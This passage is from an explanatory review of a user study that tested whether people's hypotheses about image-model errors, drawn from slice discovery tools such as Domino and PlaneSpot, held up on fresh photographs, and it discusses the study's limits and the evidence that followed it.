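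People also interpret the same group differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. One person may miss the correct hypothesis, so it makes sense to have several people describe each group independently and to test every distinct hypothesis.

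The percentages depend heavily on how Johnson and colleagues chose the photographs for the check. CLIP tends to return clear, typical pictures, which are easier for the model. For example, the model detected broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The main check allowed for this by using CLIP to find both the matching photographs and the typical ones they were compared with. Two alternative checks compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object. One of these searched for photographs that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's name alone, which turned up harder pictures.

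| Source of the groups | Main check | Compared with all photographs | Different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino ranked first and random errors last in every version, and coherence never predicted correctness. The ranking is better supported than any single figure, so the claim that "73% of hypotheses from Domino are correct" should always come with the range of 53% to 89%.

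The study has other limits. It tested one small model on five kinds of object, and the participants were students with no specialist knowledge of the photographs. A radiologist reading groups of X-rays might do better, or might be more easily drawn to a familiar explanation. The significance tests treated the hypotheses as independent, although each person wrote 12 and each group produced three, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The photographs used for checking also seem to have come from the same pool the algorithms had searched. Some may have been used to check the same hypotheses they had suggested, which would make those hypotheses look more accurate than they were.

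No later study appears to have repeated the experiment. *HiBug2* (2025) includes a user study of a newer slice discovery tool, but that study just asked four participants which of two tools they preferred. All four chose the newer one on every criterion, including how useful its groups were for debugging. Nobody checked whether the participants' conclusions about the model were true. Coherent groups misled people in the earlier study, so preference is weak evidence of accuracy.

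There is also no comparable figure for language models, where the cases are texts and another language model often writes the descriptions. The closest evidence is Stringham and colleagues' work on recovering known failure patterns, but it didn't test whether the additional descriptions were true. A team that records all its hypotheses, including those that fail on fresh data, could estimate the success rate for its own model and methods. If 25 of 50 hypotheses succeeded, the 95% interval would run from about 37% to 63%, which is narrow enough to show whether untested hypotheses deserve much trust.
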